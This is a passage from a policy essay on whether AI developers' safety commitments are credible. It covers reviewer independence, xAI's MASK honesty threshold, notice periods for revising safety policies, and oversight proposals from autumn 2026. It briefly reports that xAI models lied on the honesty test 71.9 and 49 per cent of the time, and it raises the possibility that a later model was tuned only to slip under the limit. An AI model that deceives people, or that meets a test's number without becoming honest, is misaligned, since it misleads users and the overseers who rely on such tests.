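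This is why it mattered that sceptics objected in September to METR's ties to Anthropic. METR has since disagreed with the company in public, which a reviewer eager to please would seldom do. That should make METR's future approval more persuasive. But the disagreement concerned a threshold with fairly mild consequences, and METR still agreed that the risk was low, so it doesn't show what METR would do if its findings could stop a major release.

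Version 3.0 forbids a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Individual reviewers and their superiors must also have no financial interest in the company and no family, romantic or household ties to its staff. Anthropic adds that reviewers should not depend "entirely" on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. These rules are useful, but a reviewer could follow them and still employ former Anthropic staff and use the company's models for free. Olson found both practices to be common among safety organisations.

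A reviewer has the strongest reason to be honest when it would lose more from a false approval than from an unhappy client. Its fees and access should therefore not depend on the company it reviews. Large developers must share the running costs of New York's new oversight office, for example, but do not choose its staff. Developers could similarly pay for outside reviewers through a common fund, with someone else assigning the reviewers.

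An independent audit does not help much if the standard is weak. Gallagher notes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. In financial auditing, by contrast, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards, and that SB 53 is better for not trying. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a compromise in which governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

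### Small promises and slow revisions

Outsiders can catch a developer breaking a small promise more easily than a large one if the small promise is specific. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Because xAI had named a test and a number, critics could point to an apparent breach and ask for an explanation, which would have been much harder if it had promised only to release honest models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time, which could mean that xAI had made it more honest or had only aimed to get under the limit.

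Keeping many small promises is weak evidence that a developer would resist a much greater temptation. But small promises can expose a larger breach while there is still time to respond. If a developer must publish its test results and security level every quarter, people can see when its models are approaching a threshold faster than its safeguards are improving. They can then object, or prepare to leave, before the developer decides whether to stop. A large promise is still necessary, because quarterly reports don't oblige a developer to stop.

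Developers could also make their promises more credible by limiting how they revise them. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the state laws provide for a period of notice or outside comment. In the earlier illustration, a developer gains s² times as much from an announced revision as from a secret breach, where s is the share of people's reliance that they cannot undo. If notice gave people enough time to reduce s from 0.8 to 0.4, the gain from a revision would fall from 64 per cent to 16 per cent of the gain from a secret breach.

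The notice period would need to be fairly long. If Anthropic had given six months' notice of version 3.0, the new policy would have taken effect in late August 2026, well before the company declared in November that it had met its research threshold. With twelve months' notice, the old policy would still have applied in November, including its exception for careless rivals. Kydland and Prescott's two-year period would have kept the old policy in force until 2028.

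Long notice periods would make developers live with their mistakes for longer. Developers could limit this problem by making stricter rules effective immediately and delaying only weaker ones. Someone outside the company should decide which changes are stricter and which are weaker, since a single revision often contains both. Outside comment would also force a developer to hear objections before acting, although the developer could still ignore them.

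### The proposals of autumn 2026

In late September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and asks for internal controls and an internal team to check them (Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*). With this promise too, the companies will mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept it.

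Other proposals would bring in outsiders. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in July that the industry create a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that in mid-September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body to test models before release. Elon Musk wanted companies to test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they may also exaggerate them to delay a competitor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless someone can require them to fix what the testers find.

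Amodei's November plan would do more, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Three major proposals in Congress would also let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

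| Proposal | Main provisions | Effect on reputation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Internal controls and internal checks | Adds a promise to the record | Signed in September |
| Industry standards body | Testing before release | Informs it, unless the body can stop a release | Under discussion in mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Mostly informs it | Not law |
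| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Replaces it for releases | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on capability growth | Informs it and partly replaces it | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testing, power to block training, a waiting period | Replaces it for the riskiest steps | Proposal |

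The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for harm to strangers, which reputation alone does not do. It could not deter a developer that expected to become too powerful to sue. Only the power to stop a model before it causes harm would help in that case.

A rule also shifts part of the credibility problem to the government that enforces it. Officials who have promised to block dangerous models will be tempted to make an exception when the model is their country's best and a foreign rival is close behind. They may also doubt the danger, as the Trump administration does. Amodei's waiting period would leave them less room for leniency than if they had to judge whether a model is safe enough, because an evaluator inside the company could check compliance by counting the days.
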